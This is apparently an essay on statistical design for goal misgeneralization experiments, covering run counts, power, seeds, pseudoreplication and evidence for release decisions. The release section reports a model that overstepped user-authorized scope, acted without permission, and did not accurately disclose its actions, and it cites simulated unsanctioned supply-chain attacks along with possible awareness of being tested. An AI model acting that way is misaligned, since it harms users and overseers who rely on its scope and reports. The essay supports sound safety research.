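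The 51% and 19% figures are for a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction only, while the p-value of 0.1 is two-sided. A two-sided test would miss the difference about two-thirds of the time with five seeds and 31% of the time with ten. It would need 13 seeds to miss it less than 20% of the time.

The 51% power estimate also assumes that the true difference equals the 1,382 observed in the pilot. The pilot's one-sided p-value is almost exactly 0.05, so the observed difference is right at the critical value, and under that assumption a repeat of the experiment would land above or below it about equally often. The 51% therefore follows from the p-value and adds no information. The observed difference is also a poor guess at the true one, since the pilot's 95% interval runs from about −360 to 3,130. It is better to calculate power for the smallest difference that would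 matter in practice.

### When the pilot underestimates the variance

The calculation also requires the standard deviation between runs, which a small pilot often gets wrong. With five normally distributed scores, the estimate is 6% too low on average, and in about one pilot in six it is at least 40% too low. Colas and colleagues give an example in which the estimate is 40% too low and the true effect is 0.9 standard deviations. The experimenter needs 17 seeds per algorithm but calculates that 7 are enough. With 7 seeds, the test misses the effect about half the time, while the experimenter believes the risk is 20%.

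One recommendation is to use at least 20 runs in the pilot, and more runs in the main experiment than the calculation prescribes. Few goal misgeneralization researchers can run a 20-run pilot, since every arm in the main published experiments has fewer runs than that. A smaller pilot can be used if its standard deviation is inflated. Multiplying the standard deviation of a five-run pilot by 1.56 gives a value at least as large as the true standard deviation in 80% of pilots, if the scores are normal. The main experiment then needs 2.4 times as many runs.

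Inflating the pilot's variance estimate doesn't help if the runs split into two groups and every pilot run lands in the same one. The estimate is then near zero, and the calculation gives the smallest possible number of runs.

Pilot runs can also mislead about the size of an effect. Patterson and colleagues describe the maximization bias that arises when a researcher tries many settings and keeps the best one, and they advise evaluating the chosen setting on new seeds. Suppose five versions of an intervention all reduce the adoption rate from 90% to 60%, and a researcher tries each on five runs. There is a 37% chance that at least one version will show adoption in no more than one run. A researcher who took a result of one in five, or 20%, at face value would plan about 7 runs per arm, but detecting the real fall to 60% takes about 32.

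### The two-proportion formula

When each run has a yes-or-no outcome, the standard deviation doesn't have to be estimated separately. If a run adopts the proxy with probability *p*, its outcome has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so the two adoption rates determine both the size of the change and the variance.

Let the true rates be *p*₁ in the control arm and *p*₂ in the treatment arm, with *n* runs in each and an average rate of *p̄*. The test starts from the assumption that the arms are the same, so it takes the standard error of the difference to be √[2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*n*]. At the two-sided 5% level, it reports a difference if the observed gap is more than 1.96 of these standard errors. The observed gap actually varies around *p*₁ − *p*₂ with a standard error of √{[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/*n*}. A normally distributed quantity is more than 0.84 standard errors below its mean only 20% of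 the time. For 80% power, the true gap therefore has to equal the test's cut-off plus 0.84 of the actual standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For a fall from 90% to 50%, the two terms in the numerator are 1.27 and 0.49. The square of their sum is 3.10, and dividing by 0.4² gives 19.4, which rounds up to 20 runs per arm.

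| Control adoption rate | Treatment adoption rate | Runs per arm, normal approximation | Runs per arm, with continuity correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 5 | 8 |
| 90% | 30% | 10 | 13 |
| 90% | 50% | 20 | 25 |
| 80% | 40% | 23 | 28 |
| 50% | 25% | 58 | 66 |
| 90% | 70% | 62 | 72 |
| 20% | 5% | 76 | 88 |
| 20% | 10% | 199 | 219 |

The last column corrects for the number of adopters being a whole number, and it slightly overestimates how many runs Fisher's exact test needs. An exact calculation gives 7 runs instead of 8 in the first row and 23 instead of 25 in the third. With the 20 runs from the normal approximation, Fisher's test detects a fall from 90% to 50% only 74% of the time.

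Detecting a halving of the adoption rate takes more runs when the rate starts low. A fall from 20% to 10% needs ten times as many runs as a fall from 90% to 50%, because the gap is a quarter of the size and *n* depends on its square. Researchers who want to show that an intervention works therefore have good reason to start from a recipe that misgeneralizes nearly every time. But an intervention that works there may do less, or nothing, where only one run in five misgeneralizes.

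### What small experiments can establish

An unpaired exact test needs at least four runs per arm to give a two-sided p-value below 0.05. If all four control runs adopt the proxy and no treated run does, the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. A single exception in either arm raises it to 0.14. If the true rates of adopting the proxy are 95% for control runs and 5% for treated runs, an experiment with four runs per arm has a 66% chance of a p-value below 0.05, and one with five has a 91% chance.

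With eight runs per arm and every control run adopting, at least five treated runs must not adopt for a two-sided Fisher's exact test to give p < 0.05. Four non-adopters give a p-value of 0.077, and five give 0.026. An intervention that cuts the adoption rate from 100% to 50% would reach this threshold only 36% of the time. If the control rate is 90%, eight runs per arm give 93% power to detect a fall to 10% and 22% power to detect a fall to 50%.

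Detection is even less likely in the example with five runs per arm and true rates of 80% and 40%. Fisher's test finds a significant difference in the right direction only 14% of the time. Significance requires a gap of at least four runs out of five, so any experiment of this size that finds a significant reduction will report one of at least 80 points, when the true reduction is 40. If researchers publish mainly significant results, the published effects from experiments like this one will be at least twice as large as the real ones, and anyone who uses them to plan a follow-up will use too few runs.

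The claim that an intervention eliminates the proxy needs many runs even when the data are perfect. If the true adoption rate is *p*, the chance of no adopters in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, which is a one-sided 95% bound:

| Runs, none of which adopted | Adoption rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
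| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Testing each of the eight agents on another 10,000 levels leaves the 31% where it is.

Researchers may also want to show that a change does no harm, for example that a version of an intervention that uses fewer resources prevents the proxy as well as the original. A non-significant difference isn't evidence of this, because a small experiment would miss most differences. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends choosing a margin in advance and checking that the whole 95% interval for the difference lies within it. Suppose both versions have an adoption rate of 20% and the margin is 10 points. Even the standard method, which is slightly more lenient because it uses a 90% interval, needs about 274 runs per arm for 80% power. Showing that two versions are nearly equivalent can therefore take more runs than the search for the intervention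 did.

Comparing several interventions with one control also increases the number of runs needed. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons (the Bonferroni correction) keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or below. With four interventions, each comparison needs a p-value below 0.0125, and detecting a fall from 90% to 50% takes 28 runs per arm instead of 20. Since every comparison uses the control arm, it helps to make that arm larger than the others by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of interventions, which is 2 here.

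### Dividing a budget between runs and episodes

The variance formula gives the best number of test episodes per run once we know how much compute training and testing take. Suppose a training run takes *C* units of compute, a test episode takes *c*, and each agent plays *m* episodes on levels that no other agent plays. An arm with R runs then takes R(*C* + *mc*) units, and its average has variance [V(run) + V(episode)/*m*]/R, where V(episode) includes the differences between levels.

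Multiplying the two makes R cancel, so the best *m* is the one that minimizes

[V(run) + V(episode)/*m*] × (*C* + *mc*) = V(run)*C* + V(episode)*c* + *m*V(run)*c* + V(episode)*C*/*m*

Only the last two terms depend on *m*. The first of these grows with *m* and the second shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. Hence

*m* = √[(*C*/*c*) × (V(episode)/V(run))]

The best amount of testing per agent doesn't depend on the budget, so a researcher who gets twice the money should train twice as many agents and test each one as much as before.

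In the corner maze used to test regret-based training, a run takes 200 million steps and an episode at most 128, so one run uses as many steps as 1.56 million full-length episodes. If steps are a fair measure of cost, the control arm's variances in the five-run example (0.1296 between runs and 0.0475 between episodes) make the best *m* about 760. Testing then takes 0.05% as many steps as training. (Training steps cost more than test steps because the network also has to learn from them, which would push *m* higher.)

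Choosing the wrong *m* does little harm in this case. Using 200 episodes instead of the best value, 760, raises the variance of the arm's average by only about 0.1%. If runs differ as little as they did in Reveron-Fonseca's ball-finding task, the best *m* rises to about 11,000, and testing still takes less than 1% as many steps as training.

When test episodes are expensive, it is better to use fewer of them per run. Suppose people have to judge each answer from a fine-tuned language model, and one fine-tuning run costs as much as 400 judgements. With an intraclass correlation of 0.19, the best number of answers per run is 41.

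The same formula applies to pretraining and fine-tuning, with pretraining runs in place of runs and fine-tuning runs in place of episodes. Yang and Park's standard deviations are 3.6 points between pretraining runs and 2.1 between fine-tuning runs. If pretraining costs 100 times as much as fine-tuning, the best design is to fine-tune each pretrained model about six times.

### What the designs cost

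The original CoinRun agents each took about 30 GPU-hours on an Nvidia V100. The agents in the regret experiments trained on an A100, a newer and faster chip. A corner-maze run took about 40 minutes with ordinary training and 80 minutes with a regret-based method. A keys-and-chests run, which had twice as many training steps, took about 60 and 110 minutes respectively. The table gives the GPU-hours for comparing two arms, with ordinary training as the control and, in the mazes, a regret-based method as the treatment.

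| Runs per arm | CoinRun, V100 | Corner maze, A100 | Keys and chests, A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 240 | 8 | 11 |
| 8 | 480 | 16 | 23 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 40 | 57 |
| 58 | 3,480 | 116 | 164 |
| 199 | 11,940 | 398 | 564 |

Detecting a fall from 50% to 25% in CoinRun would take 145 days on one V100, while the same test in the corner maze takes less than five days on an A100. Agents in both environments trained for 200 million steps, so the difference comes from the hardware, the software and the simplicity of the mazes.

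The compute needed for the maze experiments also depends on how researchers divide their runs among arms. The main regret experiments used about 1,200 GPU-hours, as much as 40 CoinRun runs at the original speed. About 530 of those hours went to the corner maze, with eight runs for each of 55 combinations of training method and share of distinguishing levels. The same hours would have allowed about 264 runs per arm in a single comparison at one share, enough to detect a fall from 20% to 10%. But a single comparison could not have shown at which share each method starts to fail, which was a large part of the experiments' purpose. Researchers can compromise by surveying many settings with a few runs each, then repeating one or two comparisons with many new seeds.

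### Stopping early

Researchers can save runs by testing for a difference halfway through and stopping if it is significant, as long as they adjust the threshold. Testing halfway and at the end, with a p-value threshold of 0.029 each time, gives an overall false-positive rate of 5%. For a fall from 90% to 50%, the full experiment grows from 20 to 22 runs per arm, but it stops at 11 about 46% of the time and uses 17 on average.

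The saving is larger if the intervention works better than planned. But experiments that stop early do so partly because of luck, so they overestimate the effect on average. Checking the results halfway through also means waiting for the first batch to finish, which adds 30 hours to a CoinRun experiment that could otherwise have run all its agents in parallel.

Stopping early doesn't affect a significance test if the remaining runs can't change its result. If all eight control runs adopt the proxy and four of the eight treated runs have also adopted it, the difference can't reach significance, whatever happens in the other four. A researcher who cares only about the test can stop there, although finishing the runs would give a better estimate of the adoption rate.

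### Matched seeds

Matched seeds reduce the number of runs needed only if a seed affects both arms similarly, and setting one global seed is often not enough. Patterson and colleagues give the example of two agents, one of which has an extra output layer. Initializing the larger network uses more random numbers, so the agents begin in different starting positions even with the same seed. They recommend separate random number generators for the agent and the environment.

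In a goal misgeneralization experiment, matching random elements across the two arms would let both train on the same levels in the same order, including the same few distinguishing levels. That could matter when a run contains only a dozen or so such levels. If the intervention changes the training levels, however, only the other random elements can match.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* gives a rule for the number of pairs at 80% power:

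*n* ≈ 8/(Δ/*s*)²

Here Δ is the smallest difference that matters and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs, estimated from a pilot of about ten seeds. The formula gives 32 pairs for a difference of half a standard deviation and 200 for a fifth. The caption of the guide's power plot gives nearly 80 for the smaller difference, but this is wrong, because 80 pairs would detect a difference that small only about 43% of the time.

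Pairing can be a disadvantage in very small experiments. An exact paired test reassigns the labels within each pair, so *n* pairs allow only 2ⁿ arrangements. Five pairs can't produce a p-value below 0.0625. Even with complete separation, reaching p < 0.05 takes six pairs, compared with four unpaired runs per arm. A paired t-test also has half as many degrees of freedom as an unpaired one. With five pairs, it gives a narrower interval only if the correlation between paired runs is above about 0.3. Neither Reveron-Fonseca's paired networks nor Jordan's experiments with nearly identical starting weights give much reason to expect a correlation that high. A pilot can estimate the correlation, and the researcher should choose between the two tests before the main experiment.

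### Branching from a shared checkpoint

The two runs in a pair have more in common if they share part of their training. A researcher can train one agent up to some point, save a checkpoint, and continue from it twice, once with the intervention and once without. If the intervention starts after 80% of training, a branched pair takes 1.2 runs' worth of compute instead of 2, so 20 pairs take as much compute as 24 full runs.

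The unit is then the shared stretch of training, or trunk. With R trunks and *b* branches per arm from each, the difference between the arms has variance

V(trunk × arm)/R + 2V(branch)/(R*b*)

The trunk's own effect cancels because both arms inherit it. The first term then reflects only how much the intervention's effect varies from trunk to trunk, and adding branches doesn't reduce it. This variation could be large. An intervention might redirect agents whose behavior can still change at the branch point but do nothing to agents whose behavior is already fixed on running right. Fifty branches per arm would then show a big effect or none, depending on which kind of agent the trunk produced.

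Branching can test only interventions that begin partway through training, because runs that differ from the first step, for example in their level distribution, have no shared trunk. The branch point also affects the result. Branching early gives the runs time to diverge but saves little compute. If the branch point is late, the experiment measures whether the intervention can change a goal the agent already has, rather than whether it prevents the agent from acquiring that goal.

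### Smaller models and shorter runs

A training run in a gridworld takes about 1/45 as many GPU-hours as one in CoinRun, and smaller networks can reduce this further. Researchers can then do enough runs to measure adoption rates properly and compare many interventions, but the rates may not carry over to a larger system. The variance between runs can also change with size, as it did between the two versions of BERT that Jordan fine-tuned, so a power calculation based on a small model could be badly wrong for a large one. Small models are more useful for choosing which intervention to test at scale and for finding out whether runs tend to split into groups.

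Cutting runs or episodes short can also hide variation. Patterson and colleagues tested an algorithm on Mountain Car, a simple control task, with three limits on episode length. It appeared to perform much better and vary much less between runs with a limit of 200 steps than with a limit of 10,000, because the short limit capped the losses of the worst agents. Researchers who used such a limit in a pilot would underestimate the variation and plan too few runs. Shortening training could have the same effect, since the grammar networks of Qin and colleagues all followed the wrong rule at first and only later diverged.

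### Scores instead of verdicts

Comparing proxy scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 points, and the intervention lowers the average by 25 points. A t-test on the scores needs about 24 runs per arm for 80% power. If a run counts as adopting the proxy when its score is above the control arm's average, the same change lowers the adoption rate from 50% to 20%. Detecting that difference takes 40 runs per arm, using the normal approximation for two proportions.

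Scores lose this advantage when runs form two tight clusters, because the numbers in the two-proportion table then apply to scores as well. In that case, a researcher who assumes a bell curve and plans for 24 runs will have too few.

Experimenters can instead measure something that varies more smoothly, such as the probability the agent's network gives to turning towards the coin at a point where the two goals diverge. This can show that an intervention has weakened the proxy before any agent changes its behaviour. But an agent whose probability of running past the coin falls from 99% to 90% still usually runs past it, so a shift in that probability doesn't establish a lower adoption rate.

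## What a single trained model can show

Questions about one particular model can be answered without repeated training runs. Hurlbert (2010) points out in *Pseudoreplication capstone* that random samples of insects from a sprayed and an unsprayed plot are independent for testing whether the two plots differ, but not for testing whether the treatments differ. By the same reasoning, episodes are the right observations for testing whether two particular agents differ.

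### One failure disproves a guarantee

One counterexample disproves the claim that rewarding the right behaviour throughout training always produces an agent with the intended goal, because the claim covers every agent trained this way. In *Logic of experiments in ecology*, the ecologist Oksanen (2001) bases a general defence of unreplicated experiments on this logic. He argues that a scientific prediction refers to all systems of some kind, so it must apply to any one of them.

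Repeated episodes show that the counterexample is real. An agent that runs past one coin may have done so by chance, but Langosco and colleagues' agent went through the end wall all 114 times it got there, so its behaviour was not due to chance.

A counterexample also remains valid when results are reported selectively. If a researcher trains 100 agents, finds one that misgeneralizes and publishes only that one, it is still true that misgeneralization can happen. But the researcher has to retest the chosen agent on fresh episodes, because its original score may have been high by luck. If 20 agents each have a 50% chance of pursuing the proxy in any episode, and each plays ten episodes, there is a 68% chance that at least one pursues it in eight or more.

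Few claims about training are meant to hold for every run. A developer may well respond to a failed run by saying that such failures are rare, and one failure is weak evidence against that.

### Experiments inside one model

A researcher can also run a properly replicated experiment on a single agent. *On misinterpretations of pseudoreplication and related matters* (Hurlbert, 2004) defines a manipulative experiment as one in which the experimenter can assign treatments at random to the units. If the treatment is a change to the training method, the units are training runs. If the researcher instead switches off part of a trained network, or adds a warning to a language model's prompt, in a random half of the test episodes, the units are the episodes. A test with 1,000 episodes on different levels then has 1,000 replicates.

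An experiment on one trained network supports a conclusion about that network. If switching off part of it makes the agent go for the coin, that part contributes to the agent's proxy behaviour. Another network trained the same way may have no matching part.

### Deciding whether to release a model

Studying one model in great detail makes most sense when many people are going to use it. A developer deciding on a release needs to know how this model will behave, and a second training run would produce a different model that nobody plans to release. For one fixed model, the variance of its average score is

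[V(level) + V(run × level)]/L + V(episode)/(LE)

The variance of the estimate does not include V(run), because the run effect is part of what the developer wants to measure. For a given number of episodes, this variance is smallest when each episode uses a different situation. With the variance components from Reveron-Fonseca's ball-finding task, the standard error is 0.9 points for 3,200 episodes on 3,200 levels and 5.9 points for 100 episodes on each of 32 levels.

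On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, on the two shortcomings found in internal tests. The model fell short in staying within the scope the user had authorized and in reporting its work back to the user. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done.

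Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations that the original Wall Street Journal report did not name. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, it sometimes continued without asking permission and turned to external tools when doing so could be unsafe. It had also become better at finishing tasks, and Jain said that balancing persistence against staying in scope remains difficult.

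OpenAI was therefore comparing two finished models on the same kinds of behaviour, and test episodes are the right evidence for that. None of these accounts gives the scores, the number of test situations or the number of attempts at each, so outsiders can't tell how large the gap was.

Ruling out a rare failure requires testing a model in many situations. If it behaves well in 3,000 independent situations, its failure rate could still plausibly be 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 failures a day at a million tasks a day. The evidence is much weaker if the 3,000 situations are small variations on 50 scenarios.

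The test conditions also have to resemble real use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in 29.2% of attempts. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and AISI noted that the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have affected some of its behaviour. More simulations under the same conditions would not show how much either factor mattered.

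Knowing how often a training method produces misbehaving models can also help with a release decision, because tests miss some of them. Suppose a developer's tests catch 90% of misbehaving models and pass every good one. If half of the method's runs produce a misbehaving model, 9% of the models that pass will misbehave. If only 5% of runs do, 0.5% of the models that pass will misbehave.

### What one run per arm leaves open

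OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the regression, according to Digital Trends. This is a question about training, and comparing the two finished models can't answer it because they differ in everything OpenAI changed between them and in random variation between their training runs.

If a method has an 80% adoption rate, two runs will end up with different goals 32% of the time, even if the developer changes only one thing between them and that change has no effect.

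One run is also weak evidence about what the next run will do. If every adoption rate seemed equally plausible beforehand and the first run adopts the proxy, the probability that the second will adopt it is two-thirds.

Developers rarely repeat a frontier training run, since the compute could go towards a better model. Branching several runs from a saved checkpoint is more realistic, though it would test a suspected change only on models that start from that checkpoint.

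Successive versions of a model can partly substitute for repeated runs. If five versions with different training data and settings behave alike on the same tests, chance probably has little effect on that behaviour, because the random factors in training also differed between versions. If the versions behave differently, there is no way to tell how much of the difference is due to chance and how much to the changes in training.

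In AISI's tests, the rate of simulated supply-chain attacks was 0% for GPT-5.5 (on a smaller set of tests), 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra. This is evidence that Astra carries out these attacks more often than the older models. It is much weaker evidence of a trend that will continue, because three rates in random order would rise with each release one time in six. Versions may also share a pretraining run, in which case chance effects of that run would affect all of them.

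### The dispute among ecologists

Ecologists who experiment on whole lakes or islands can seldom afford many of them either. Oksanen argues that insisting on replication pushes researchers towards plots too small to test their hypotheses. He accepts that an unreplicated experiment can't strictly establish that the treatment caused a difference. He proposes calculating the probability that the difference would arise without any treatment effect:

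*p*₀ = *p*ᵥ + *p*ₗ − *p*ᵥ*p*ₗ

Here *p*ᵥ is the probability that sampling error and random variation within the sites would produce the difference, and *p*ₗ is the probability that some local factor other than the treatment would. Statistics give *p*ᵥ, but researchers have to judge *p*ₗ from their knowledge of the system. Ecologists on rocky shores removed a strong predator or competitor and saw changes far beyond the normal variation, so *p*ₗ was close to zero. For trained agents, *p*ₗ is the probability that chance variation between training runs explains the difference, and more episodes reduce only *p*ᵥ.

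Hurlbert replied that enough measurements will make a useless treatment look effective, as in his beetle example, and that half of these false effects will be in the predicted direction. Oksanen, in *The devil lies in details* (2004), answered that this applies only if any difference in the right direction counts as a success. He predicts dramatic changes that would be very unlikely otherwise. He imagines Galileo dropping a light and a heavy ball 100 times. The heavy ball would land first by a tiny but statistically significant margin, and a strict reading of the test would favour Aristotle.

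Oksanen is right that the size of an effect matters, and his argument applies to agents if runs of the same recipe are similar. It fails if runs split into two groups, because normal variation between runs then covers almost the whole range of scores. If 80% of runs in both arms adopt the proxy, then 16% of the time the control agent will adopt it and the treated agent won't. Even if their scores differ by 90 points, *p*ₗ is still 0.16.

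His argument from "all" to "any" has a similar limit. Most claims about training methods are about rates, and a single run can't refute a claim that 80% of runs adopt the proxy, whether or not that run adopts it.

Oksanen would also rather fund many unreplicated experiments in different places, and combine them in a meta-analysis, than a few replicated ones. Hurlbert doubts that a meta-analysis can make up for noisy inputs. For claims about environments in general, the variance formula supports Oksanen's preference. In the earlier example with 40 runs, the standard error was 15 points with four environment families and five runs per arm in each. With 20 families and one run per arm in each, it is 12. But no single family's result can then be trusted, and the average is unbiased only if researchers publish all 20 results.

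Behavioural scientists took up the dispute in 2009, when Schank and Koehnle published *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem*. They argued that Hurlbert's concept rests on a misunderstanding of statistical independence. *An Ancient Black Art* (Koehnle and Schank, 2009), their rejoinder to critics, defends this view with an example that Hurlbert quotes, of fish in a pond. It argues that measuring one fish gives no information about the size of the others, so the measurements are independent.

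Once an experimenter knows that an agent has adopted the proxy, one episode gives almost no information about the next. But before testing an agent from a training recipe with an 80% adoption rate, the experimenter doesn't know whether it has adopted the proxy. Suppose adopters pursue the proxy in 95% of episodes and other agents do so in 5%. The chance that the agent pursues the proxy in its next episode is then 94% after one proxy episode and 21% after one intended-goal episode. Episodes from the same agent are therefore far from independent when the experimenter doesn't know whether it is an adopter.

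Schank and Koehnle also objected that averaging within units reduces power. Hurlbert answers that testing the averages gives the same p-value for the treatment as a full nested analysis, so the objection doesn't apply to agents that play equal numbers of episodes.

*Don't let spurious accusations of pseudoreplication limit our ability to learn* (Davies and Gray, 2015) defends research on events that happen only once, such as a wildfire or a flood. Of the 103 ecologists who answered the paper's survey, 58% had faced a question for which they felt pseudoreplication was unavoidable, though people with a grievance were probably more likely to respond.

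One of Davies and Gray's examples is a Scottish farm where a single fence kept livestock off about half the land. The researchers tested only whether the vegetation differed between the two sides. They used knowledge of the site to interpret the difference and treated the effect of grazing as a hypothesis for a wider study. AI researchers can do the same with a frontier model by showing that one version behaves worse than another and suggesting a change in training as an untested explanation. Davies and Gray concede that mixed-effects models can't solve the problem when there is only one treated and one untreated site.

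### Valid tests with one run per condition

Hurlbert and Oksanen agree that some designs support a test even though no treated condition has a second run.

If the treatment is expensive, Oksanen suggests replicating only the controls. With eight control runs and normally distributed scores, the treated run has to lie more than 2.5 sample standard deviations from the control average to be significant at the 5% level. With yes-or-no verdicts, significance at that level requires 20 control runs that all adopt the proxy and a treated run that doesn't, which gives a p-value of 1/21. Oksanen warns that such a test can't distinguish a treatment that changes the average from one that only makes outcomes more variable, in which case the one treated agent might be a lucky result.

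If the treatment can vary in amount, Hurlbert recommends fitting a line through one unit at each level and using the deviations from the line to estimate the variation between units. This suits CoinRun arms with increasing shares of randomly placed coins. Six arms with one run each leave four degrees of freedom for testing the slope. If the true relationship is curved, the deviations usually overestimate the variation between runs, which makes the test more conservative.

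His other example is a two-factor experiment with one unit for each combination. A researcher could fine-tune four pretrained models with each of three recipes, in 12 runs, and estimate the error from the variation left after accounting for the average effects of model and recipe. This estimate has six degrees of freedom. If the recipes' effects differ between models, the test again becomes more conservative.

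### Matching the claim to the unit

The designs in the table are the smallest that can support each claim at about the 5% level. Several reach that level only if the results are completely one-sided.

| Claim | What to repeat | Least design |
|---|---|---|
| This training method can produce a model that pursues the proxy | Episodes | One run, with a retest on fresh episodes |
| This model fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases | Test situations | About 3,000 independent situations typical of real use, with no failures |
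| This model behaves worse than its predecessor on tests of this kind | Test situations | Both models on the same situations, many of them |
| This part of the network drives this model's behaviour | Episodes | One model, with the part switched off in a random half of the episodes |
| This method produces such models more than half the time | Training runs | Five runs, all of which do |
| This intervention lowers the proxy-adoption rate | Training runs in both arms | Four per arm if the arms separate completely, 23 to detect a fall from 90% to 50% |
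| This intervention works across pretrained models or environment families | Pretrained models or families | Six, each with a treated and an untreated run, all changing in the same direction |
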